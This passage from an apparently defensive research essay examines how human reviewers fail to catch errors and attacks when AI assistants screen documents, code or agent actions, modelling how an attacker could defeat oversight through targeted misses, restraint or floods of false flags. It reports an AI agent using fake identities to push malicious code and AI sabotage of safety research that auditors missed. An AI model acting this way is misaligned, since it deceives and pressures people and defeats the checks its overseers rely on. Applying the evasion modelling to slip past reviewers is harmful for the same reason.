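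The difference between an aid that marked nothing and one that marked the wrong place may partly come from the scoring. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who believed a misplaced box and overlooked the real cancer would still be scored as correct. The result for the aid that marked nothing is clearer, and it is also closer to the case where an assistant passes a targeted item without comment.

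Kunar also varied when the aid appeared. In the first experiment, participants could judge the image alone and then choose whether to see the boxes. They asked for the boxes only 34 per cent of the time. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17 per cent instead of 30. In the second experiment, participants judged the image alone and then always saw the boxes. Overall misses fell from 29 to 21 per cent.

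That improvement gives little reason to expect protection against an attack. It came from the images with a misplaced box, where the scoring is least reliable, and participants spent only about half a second on their second look. When the aid marked nothing, judging the image first made no detectable difference, possibly because people search less carefully when they know an aid will check after them. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues supports this explanation. Its participants looked at less of the image before the aid appeared than when they had no aid.

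Kunar's experiments had no group without an aid, so they can't show whether a silent aid is worse than none. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), an earlier experiment did make that comparison, and people missed more cancers when the aid failed than when they never had one.

Most reviewing assistants write a verdict instead of drawing a box. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested written verdicts in four experiments with 152 participants in total. Each participant saw 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 clear images. In two experiments, a message such as "Cancer Present" appeared only on flagged images. In the other two, every image carried a verdict, and unflagged images were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

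Overall, participants missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged them, especially when it gave a verdict on every image. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to do more harm than silence. However, in the experiment where the aid marked some images "Cancer Likely" and otherwise stayed silent, participants missed more of the flagged cancers, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. If the main result carries over to documents, a reviewer may be less likely to notice the two bad applications among 173 marked "no problems found" than if the assistant had only listed the 27 it suspected.

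### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents often review many harmless items in a row. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

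A careful user should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe, so an approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove that people click without reading. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who catches every dangerous request and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points below that of a user who approves everything without reading.

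Anthropic points out that the same product's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they are willing to disagree with it. But plans are only loosely comparable to single commands. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a command that lists the files in a folder gives them little to object to. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, which is stronger evidence that people avoid the check.

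A seeded test case gives better evidence, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

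The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but the prevalence effect could produce the same pattern, because each harmless request gives a tester more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which would help distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity.

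The 13.6 per cent figure may also underestimate the rate in ordinary use. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the result in support of a product change that lets an automated classifier, rather than the user, approve most actions. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

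Human checks sometimes succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) how an AI agent it was testing used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused.

### From images to documents

Apart from the permission requests, nearly all of this evidence comes from visual search. A radiologist typically decides within about a minute whether one image contains a suspicious area. A person who reviews text or code chooses how closely to read, can reread passages, and may have to connect a budget on page 4 with a staff list on page 31. None of these experiments varied the share of bad documents and measured how many of them readers missed.

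The prevalence effect probably applies to documents in some form, because neither of its main causes depends on pictures. A reviewer can stop reading too early, or notice an odd number and decide it isn't worth asking about. The size of the effect is unknown and probably depends on the job. An engineer who approves hundreds of commands a day learns from experience that they are almost always safe. A conference referee with four papers sees too few to learn this way, though they may still assume that authors are honest.

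Document review can also be harder because a reviewer may read all of a well-prepared fraud attentively and still not recognise it. More attention would not help in that case. These experiments mostly avoided this difficulty; Kunar chose cancers that were easy to recognise once a participant looked at them, so a miss usually meant that the participant had not looked properly.

Attacks may also be much rarer than any target in these experiments. If one document in 10,000 is a target, a laboratory would have to show people 500,000 documents to include 50 targets. Evans and colleagues needed nine months of normal hospital work to place their 50 cancer cases at a prevalence of about one in a hundred.

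## Noticing that the assistant has become unreliable

A reviewer who realises that the assistant has become unreliable can stop using it, which undoes far more of an attacker's work than correcting one wrong verdict. But the reviewer has to notice a change in a system that has mostly been right, often while busy with something else.

### Steady automation and complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people monitored imperfect automation in a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail for a group of 24. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected most faults. They knew that the software would miss some faults and that they had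 to catch those. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and uncaught faults disappeared after ten seconds.

For some participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of this group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. At first, the groups were about equally good at catching the faults the software missed. After 40 minutes, participants with variable software were catching more than 80 per cent of them, while those with constant software were still catching only a low proportion.

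Within the constant group, people whose software consistently missed seven of every 16 faults were not significantly more watchful than people whose software missed two. The researchers had predicted the gap between the constant and variable groups on the theory that people form a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way. For the last 20 minutes, they switched off the software's fault detection completely. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

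The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The problem therefore seems to come from dividing attention, and a reviewer with nothing else to do might stay alert. But the grant reviewer has to split time between flagged and unflagged applications, and each application takes far longer to check than a gauge.

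### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI starts to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians, including specialists. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. They had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in validation.

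The researchers edited the recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60 per cent in the second ten, 50 per cent in the third and 0 in the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign of a serious malfunction. Half of the 40 recommendations were wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) reported a decline.

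Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they overruled enough of the bad advice to do better than the AI, but not enough to do as well as people without it.

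The study also tested *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. Half of the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52.1 per cent right, while those who saw the recommendation first got 64.6 per cent right.

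The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Although the pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and each person classified just ten recordings in that block. There is stronger evidence that making an independent judgement did not protect people from an AI that was always wrong.

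The participants' first judgements did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, even when the sounds and pictures no longer matched. Harder recordings or tiredness are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in accuracy. The participants could still classify the sounds, but gave up some of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

### Doubting oneself instead of the AI

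Schlicker and colleagues think participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no worse than before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement.

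A rough calculation shows why that would be a natural reaction. Suppose a physician classifies 75 per cent of the sounds correctly and makes errors that are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree.

| AI accuracy (%) | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96 (as advertised) | 2.7 |
| 90 (first block) | 3.0 |
| 60 (second block) | 4.5 |
| 50 (third block) | 5.0 |
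| 0 (fourth block) | 7.5 |

The AI's error rate quadruples between the first and second blocks, but the physician sees only one or two more disagreements, and a disagreement does not show who is wrong. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, it would be right in about 89 per cent of disagreements, so a physician who believed the advertised figure would have good reason to defer to it. In the second block, it would actually be right in only a third of them. Failing to notice the problem in the fourth block is harder to excuse, because 7 or 8 disagreements in ten recordings should make anyone suspicious of an AI that is supposedly almost always right.

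The researchers call their account tentative, and the evidence for it is limited. On five-point scales, average confidence after the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, almost the same drop. Trust ratings varied much more between participants, so a fall in trust would take longer to reach statistical significance even if both declined at the same pace.

The design has other limits. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order and very quickly, whereas a real malfunction might be subtle or come and go. Nobody can tell how much of the last block's result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures. The participants worked in a quiet setting without a patient present or further clinical information, and nearly half had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. In a hospital, that information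 might expose a bad recommendation, but time pressure and interruptions would make it easier to miss.

### Learning from feedback

Participants in the heart-sound study were not told which classifications were correct. People who get that information adjust, but slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After every ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. The aid's accuracy changed without warning in most conditions, in one case from 90 per cent to 30. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true rate and never fully caught up. The most recent outcomes had a particularly large influence on these estimates.

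One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compare, the *delta rule*, captures this kind of learning in a single line:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how strongly each new outcome counts. If α is 0.1 and a reviewer thinks the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, one known error lowers that estimate to 81 per cent, and about six correct verdicts in a row bring it back to 90. If the reviewer misses the error and counts the verdict as correct, the estimate rises to 91 per cent.

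Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters when an AI argues for its answers. Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the last question it always disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often the student then adopted its answer.

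| Student's first answer to the last question | Feedback after each question | AI right on first four (%) | AI wrong on first four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure | No | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and correct | No | 38 | 48 |

The AI's bad record covered only four conversations, but it had been wrong in all of them. With feedback, this record made the AI much less persuasive, although it still convinced most of the unsure students. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent was in the opposite direction to the one expected, and could easily be due to chance.

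The students had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure about, those who disagreed with the AI accepted its answer 84 per cent of the time when it was true and 57 per cent when it was false. They resisted some falsehoods but did not become more suspicious of the AI. When they felt unsure about the last question, they were no more likely to resist a false answer than a true one.

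### Assistants that turn bad partway through

An attacker could compromise an assistant after it has worked well for some time. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) imitated this on a small scale in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people questions about news and history videos, each under five minutes long. Some participants had an AI assistant that answered accurately for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the third.

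In that round, participants who had not watched the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20 per cent of the time. These participants gave 45 per cent of the answers about short videos and 60 per cent of those about long ones. Participants who had watched that part were right only 5 to 9 percentage points less often than people with no AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether participants had an honest assistant, a deceptive one or none.

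A few people became suspicious. On short videos, participants asked the AI and then checked the video for about 16 per cent of answers when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 8 per cent when it was honest. The third round had only three questions, so participants had little time to notice a pattern. People who chose to watch the videos may also have been more careful in general. But the short videos lasted less than a minute, so checking one took far less time than reading a grant application would.

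People recover somewhat with more exposure to an unreliable assistant. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which the share of good advice dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 of the 30 trials. Players' final moves were good 70 per cent of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 21 per cent in the next five and 33 per cent in the last five. The moves that players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline. Only about four of the 48 players whose earlier results allowed a comparison got back to 90 per cent of their previous level.

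Distrusting the assistant all the time is a poor substitute for noticing when it becomes unreliable. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, 244 people answered questions about art with an AI's help. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, probably because they rejected much of its advice without distinguishing good from bad.

### Checking an AI agent's code

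People who supervise AI agents may see work that passes every automatic test but still contains a serious mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

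One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant. More skilled programmers found more defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

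After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the other three, up from 10 of 36. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence remained just as high when they missed a defect.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the delta rule with a large α, in which a single success quickly restores trust.

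But the samples are very small: 12 people in the first comparison and six in the second. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants found about two in five silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the evidence for a rapid loss of attention as only suggestive.

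People may do badly at detecting deliberate deception even when they know they are looking for it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that 25 auditors with AI help were little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 0.77), where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

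### An attacker who holds back

In most of these experiments, the assistant suddenly began giving wrong answers about half the time or more. A careful attacker has no reason to let that happen. For example, someone who wants one fraudulent application out of 200 to pass needs the assistant to be wrong about that application and as accurate as before on the other 199.

This restraint makes the change far harder to detect, even with perfect records. A conventional statistical test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent with such a test, as in the heart-sound study, an organisation would need to know the right answers for about 30 items before the change and 30 after it.

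Suppose an attacker gets one extra bad application past the grant assistant in every batch, so that it misses three out of ten bad applications instead of two. The same test would need about 290 bad applications from before the change and 290 from after it. At ten per batch, someone would have to read every application in 29 batches from before the change and 29 from after, or about 11,600 applications. If the attacker acts only once, the test has no lasting change in the miss rate to detect.

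The reviewer has much less evidence than this test assumes, because nobody opens application 114 and sound verdicts on the flagged applications keep making the assistant look reliable. None of the experiments tested an assistant that worked honestly for months and then failed on one chosen item. But people in the experiments often missed much larger changes, so there is little reason to expect a reviewer to notice this one.

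Discovering the fraud later might not reveal the attack either. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers instructed the unhelpful AI to argue for the wrong answers. Students who got feedback could tell that it was usually wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The grant assistant already misses two bad applications in a typical batch, so a reviewer who learned about application 114 could attribute the miss to ordinary error.

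## How human and assistant errors combine under attack

An organisation can have an accurate assistant and careful reviewers and still catch fewer targeted items than the reviewers would catch alone. A short formula shows when this happens. It uses three error rates, all measured on bad items:

- *a* is the assistant's miss rate.
- *s* is the human's miss rate when the assistant is silent.
- *f* is the human's miss rate when the assistant flags an item.

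The assistant misses a share *a* of the bad items, and the human passes a share *s* of those. It flags the other 1 − *a*, and the human passes a share *f* of those. Together, the human and the assistant therefore miss

M = a·s + (1 − a)·f

If *u* is the same person's miss rate on the same items without an assistant, the assistant reduces misses only when M is below *u*. As long as *s* is greater than *f*, that means

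a < (u − f) / (s − f)

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) sets out the same formula for breast-cancer screening with software that marks suspicious areas. It points out that M cannot fall below *f* unless the readers change. Even if the software marked every cancer, readers would still dismiss some of the marked ones.

### An illustrative example

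Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of bad items (*u* = 0.20). With an assistant, the reviewer misses 60 per cent of the bad items the assistant does not flag (*s* = 0.60) and 5 per cent of those it does (*f* = 0.05). These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the assistant misses 5 per cent of ordinary bad items, the team misses 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75 per cent of them, far fewer than the reviewer would miss alone. But if the assistant misses 90 per cent of targeted items, the team misses 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 54.5 per cent of those, which is far more. The team and the reviewer alone miss the same share when the assistant's miss rate, *a*, is 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. The assistant's overall miss rate reaches that level when attackers target about 26 per cent of bad items.

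Automation bias raises *s*. The table shows what happens when *s* changes and the other numbers stay the same.

| s | Team misses, ordinary items (%) | Team misses, targeted items (%) | Break-even a | Share of bad items targeted at break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.75 | 18.5 | 1.00 | never reached |
| 0.40 | 6.75 | 36.5 | 0.43 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 7.75 | 54.5 | 0.27 | 26 |
| 0.80 | 8.75 | 72.5 | 0.20 | 18 |
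| 1.00 | 9.75 | 90.5 | 0.16 | 13 |

In the top row, the reviewer checks unflagged items as carefully as if there were no assistant, and in the bottom row they never catch a problem in an unflagged item. The two reviewers' miss rates differ by only 4 percentage points on ordinary items, because the assistant rarely misses anything there, but by 72 points on targeted items. An organisation that measures misses only on ordinary items could easily overlook that its reviewers have stopped checking unflagged ones.

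The value of *s* for targeted items is hard to estimate from ordinary work, because the items an assistant misses by accident tend to be hard for people too, as in Alberdi's mammogram experiment. An application prepared to fool an assistant may be easy to reject for anyone who reads it, which would lower both *u* and *s*. A fraud designed to deceive people as well would raise both.

Averages over different kinds of item can also mislead. In a numerical example by Strigini and colleagues, 90 per cent of cancers are easy to detect and 10 per cent are difficult. The software misses 7 per cent of the easy ones and 41 per cent of the difficult ones. When it misses a cancer instead of marking it, the readers' miss rate rises from 14 to 18 per cent for easy cancers, but from 40 to 90 per cent for difficult ones. Together, the readers and software miss 18.9 per cent of all cancers. Cutting the software's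 misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this to 18.7 per cent, while the same cut on the rarer difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 per cent. An attacker therefore has the most to gain from causing software errors on the items where readers depend most on the software.

### Sensible reliance is also exploitable

The formula takes *s* and *f* as given, but signal detection theory can explain what determines them. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed factories, flight decks and control rooms where an automated monitor alerts a human monitor. They treated both as detectors that receive noisy and partly overlapping information about the same process. The human's decisions depend on that information, on whether an alert has sounded, and on how the human responds to alerts.

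*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a rule for the best response to an aid. A person should require less evidence to reject an item after an alert and more when there is no alert, by amounts that depend only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose an assistant flags 95 per cent of bad items and 5 per cent of good ones. A good item is then 19 times as likely as a bad one to go unflagged (0.95/0.05), so the reviewer should require 19 times as much evidence to reject an unflagged item as they would without the assistant.

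Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of bad items and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If the reviewer still reads every item as carefully as before and follows the rule exactly, the standard model gives *s* ≈ 0.71 and *f* ≈ 0.01. On ordinary items, the reviewer's miss rate drops from 20 to about 5 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to about 3 per cent. On targeted items with *a* = 0.90, the team misses about 64 per cent.

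When the assistant flags no problem, that is strong evidence that an ordinary item is sound but almost no evidence about one that an attacker has targeted. The reviewer can't tell which kind they are reading, so even a diligent, unbiased reviewer can be misled. Training reviewers to rely on the assistant exactly as much as its record justifies would therefore not protect them.

In experiments, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022). Moving it too little gives some protection against an attack. If the same reviewer made only half of the recommended shift, the team would miss about 8 per cent of ordinary bad items instead of 5, but 40 per cent of targeted ones instead of 64. However, Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which participants seemed to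 pay less attention to the sound they were supposed to detect when a visual cue was highly reliable, although the sound alone was still better evidence than the cue. A good assistant may likewise make people read less carefully.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculate how much a human can add to an aid's performance. If the human and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. If the aid's sensitivity is 2 and the human's is 1, it reaches only about 2.06. An organisation with a very good assistant may conclude from ordinary performance that the human contributes almost nothing. But these calculations assume that the aid is equally good on every item. On an item that an attacker targets, the human may be the only working check.

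### When most flags are false

The example has so far assumed that the reviewer takes flags seriously, which is difficult when bad items are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 items are bad, and the assistant flags 95 per cent of bad items and 5 per cent of good ones. It flags 19 bad items and 499 good ones, so only 3.7 per cent of its flags are correct. Checking all 518 at 15 minutes each would take about 130 hours. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often produce mostly false warnings.

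*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. This causes frequent false alarms, which reduce operators' trust, and operators respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured this effect in 138 students who had to respond to alarms during a demanding task. The share of alarms that were true was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on the condition. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to that share, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others responded to all or none of the alarms.

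A reviewer who did the same with the 518 flags would open about 19 of them and, on average, find fewer than one of the 19 bad items. That would raise *f* from 0.05 to about 0.96. This extrapolation is extreme, because the lowest rate in the experiment was 25 per cent and a reviewer can often glance at a flag before dismissing it. But an organisation cannot assume that *f* stays low just because the assistant's hit rate is high.

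Similar behaviour occurs in real work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer expected colleagues to ignore an AI code reviewer because its first versions had produced so many unhelpful comments. In the same study, 45 per cent of surveyed developers frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had left unanswered, although some comments may not have needed a response.

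The effect is not universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings, and it cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. It also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the formula, false alarms can raise *f* and lower *s* at the same time.

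An adversary could exploit the cry-wolf effect without making the assistant miss anything. If they can get many harmless items flagged, reviewers will learn that flags usually mean nothing and may dismiss a later flag on a bad item. In the example, another 500 false flags would reduce the share of real ones from 3.7 to 1.9 per cent. Even if a reviewer never lost trust in the flags but had time to open only 100 at random, the extra flags would cut their chance of reaching any particular bad item from 19 to 10 per cent. The adversary would risk little, because each harmless item would survive inspection. The experiments cited here did not test deliberate false alarms, but the students' response to accidental ones makes the tactic plausible.

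The organisation could respond by raising the assistant's threshold for flagging items. With the same sensitivity, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of bad items would produce about 88 flags instead of 518, and 18 per cent of the 88 would be real. The assistant would then miss four bad items instead of one. Which setting is better depends on what the reviewer does with the flags. Sorkin and Woods concluded more generally that the best threshold for the automated monitor alone is not the best for the team, and that designers should consider the human's workload when setting it.

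### Adding a second assistant

A second assistant might catch what the first one misses. Suppose both have the same miss rate *m*. If their errors are unrelated, both miss a given bad item with probability m². Otherwise, the probability also depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both miss exactly the same items:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

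For *m* = 0.1, the probability that both assistants miss is 1 per cent at ρ = 0 and 5.5 per cent at ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 0.5, the extra assistant catches fewer than half of the first one's misses.

Several recent studies have measured this correlation between language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models could tell if claims were true. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models could tell what follows from a sentence, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used exam-style questions. The last column of the table applies the formula to two assistants that each miss 10 per cent of bad items.

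| Study | Models | Average ρ | Both would miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Chen, harder questions | 15 models from nine families | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| Chen, easier questions | 15 models from nine families | 0.46 | 5.1 |
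| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies and were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and also found that more accurate models share more errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance.

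Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues checked this by randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the reference answers, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that check on the open-weight models, which were wrong over a third of the time. The three leading models were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, so a few bad reference answers could account for much more of their shared error.

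Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, because a partner's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of its greater independence.

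Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one can reduce shared errors, but it produces more disagreements, each of which a person would have to settle. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong 11 per cent of the time on average and open-weight models 34 per cent. The average correlation between errors was 0.44 for two leading models and 0.07 for a leading and an open-weight model. Based on these averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5 per cent of items, and a mixed pair on about 4.8 per cent. The mixed pair would disagree on about 35 per cent of items, compared with 11 per cent for two leading models.

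Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli's nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, and on 5.1 per cent of items all nine were wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent voters by a similar measure. Both studies used tasks that involve interpretation and counted the answer most human annotators chose as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

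That explanation works less well for mathematics, where Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2 per cent). Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more fail together, so an organisation with a large panel has to measure joint failures directly. A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

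All of these figures describe accidental errors. An adversary can look for an item that several models will miss, so errors under attack are more correlated than the accidental errors measured here. In the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 44 of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked against Opus 4.5. The transfer rates may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another.

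Suppose a targeted item has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the first assistant and, if it does, a 44 to 81 per cent chance of getting past the second. Both would then miss it 40 to 73 per cent of the time. With *s* and *f* as in the illustrative example, the team would miss 27 to 45 per cent of targeted items. That is better than the 54.5 per cent missed with one assistant, but worse than the 20 per cent the reviewer would miss working alone. The second assistant would also increase the number of false flags, from 499 to about 973 if each assistant independently flagged 5 per cent of the 9,980 good items in the base-rate example.

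### Learning, time limits and unequal harm

The formula treats *s* and *f* as constants, but people change as they work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned correctly that the agents' code was usually sound, but the drop in comments suggests that they also inspected it less closely.

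Improving the assistant can cause such a change. If its miss rate on ordinary items falls from 5 to 2 per cent and reviewers relax so that *s* rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the team's miss rate on those items falls from 7.75 to 6.5 per cent. On targeted items, where *a* is still 0.90, the team's miss rate rises from 54.5 to 72.5 per cent.

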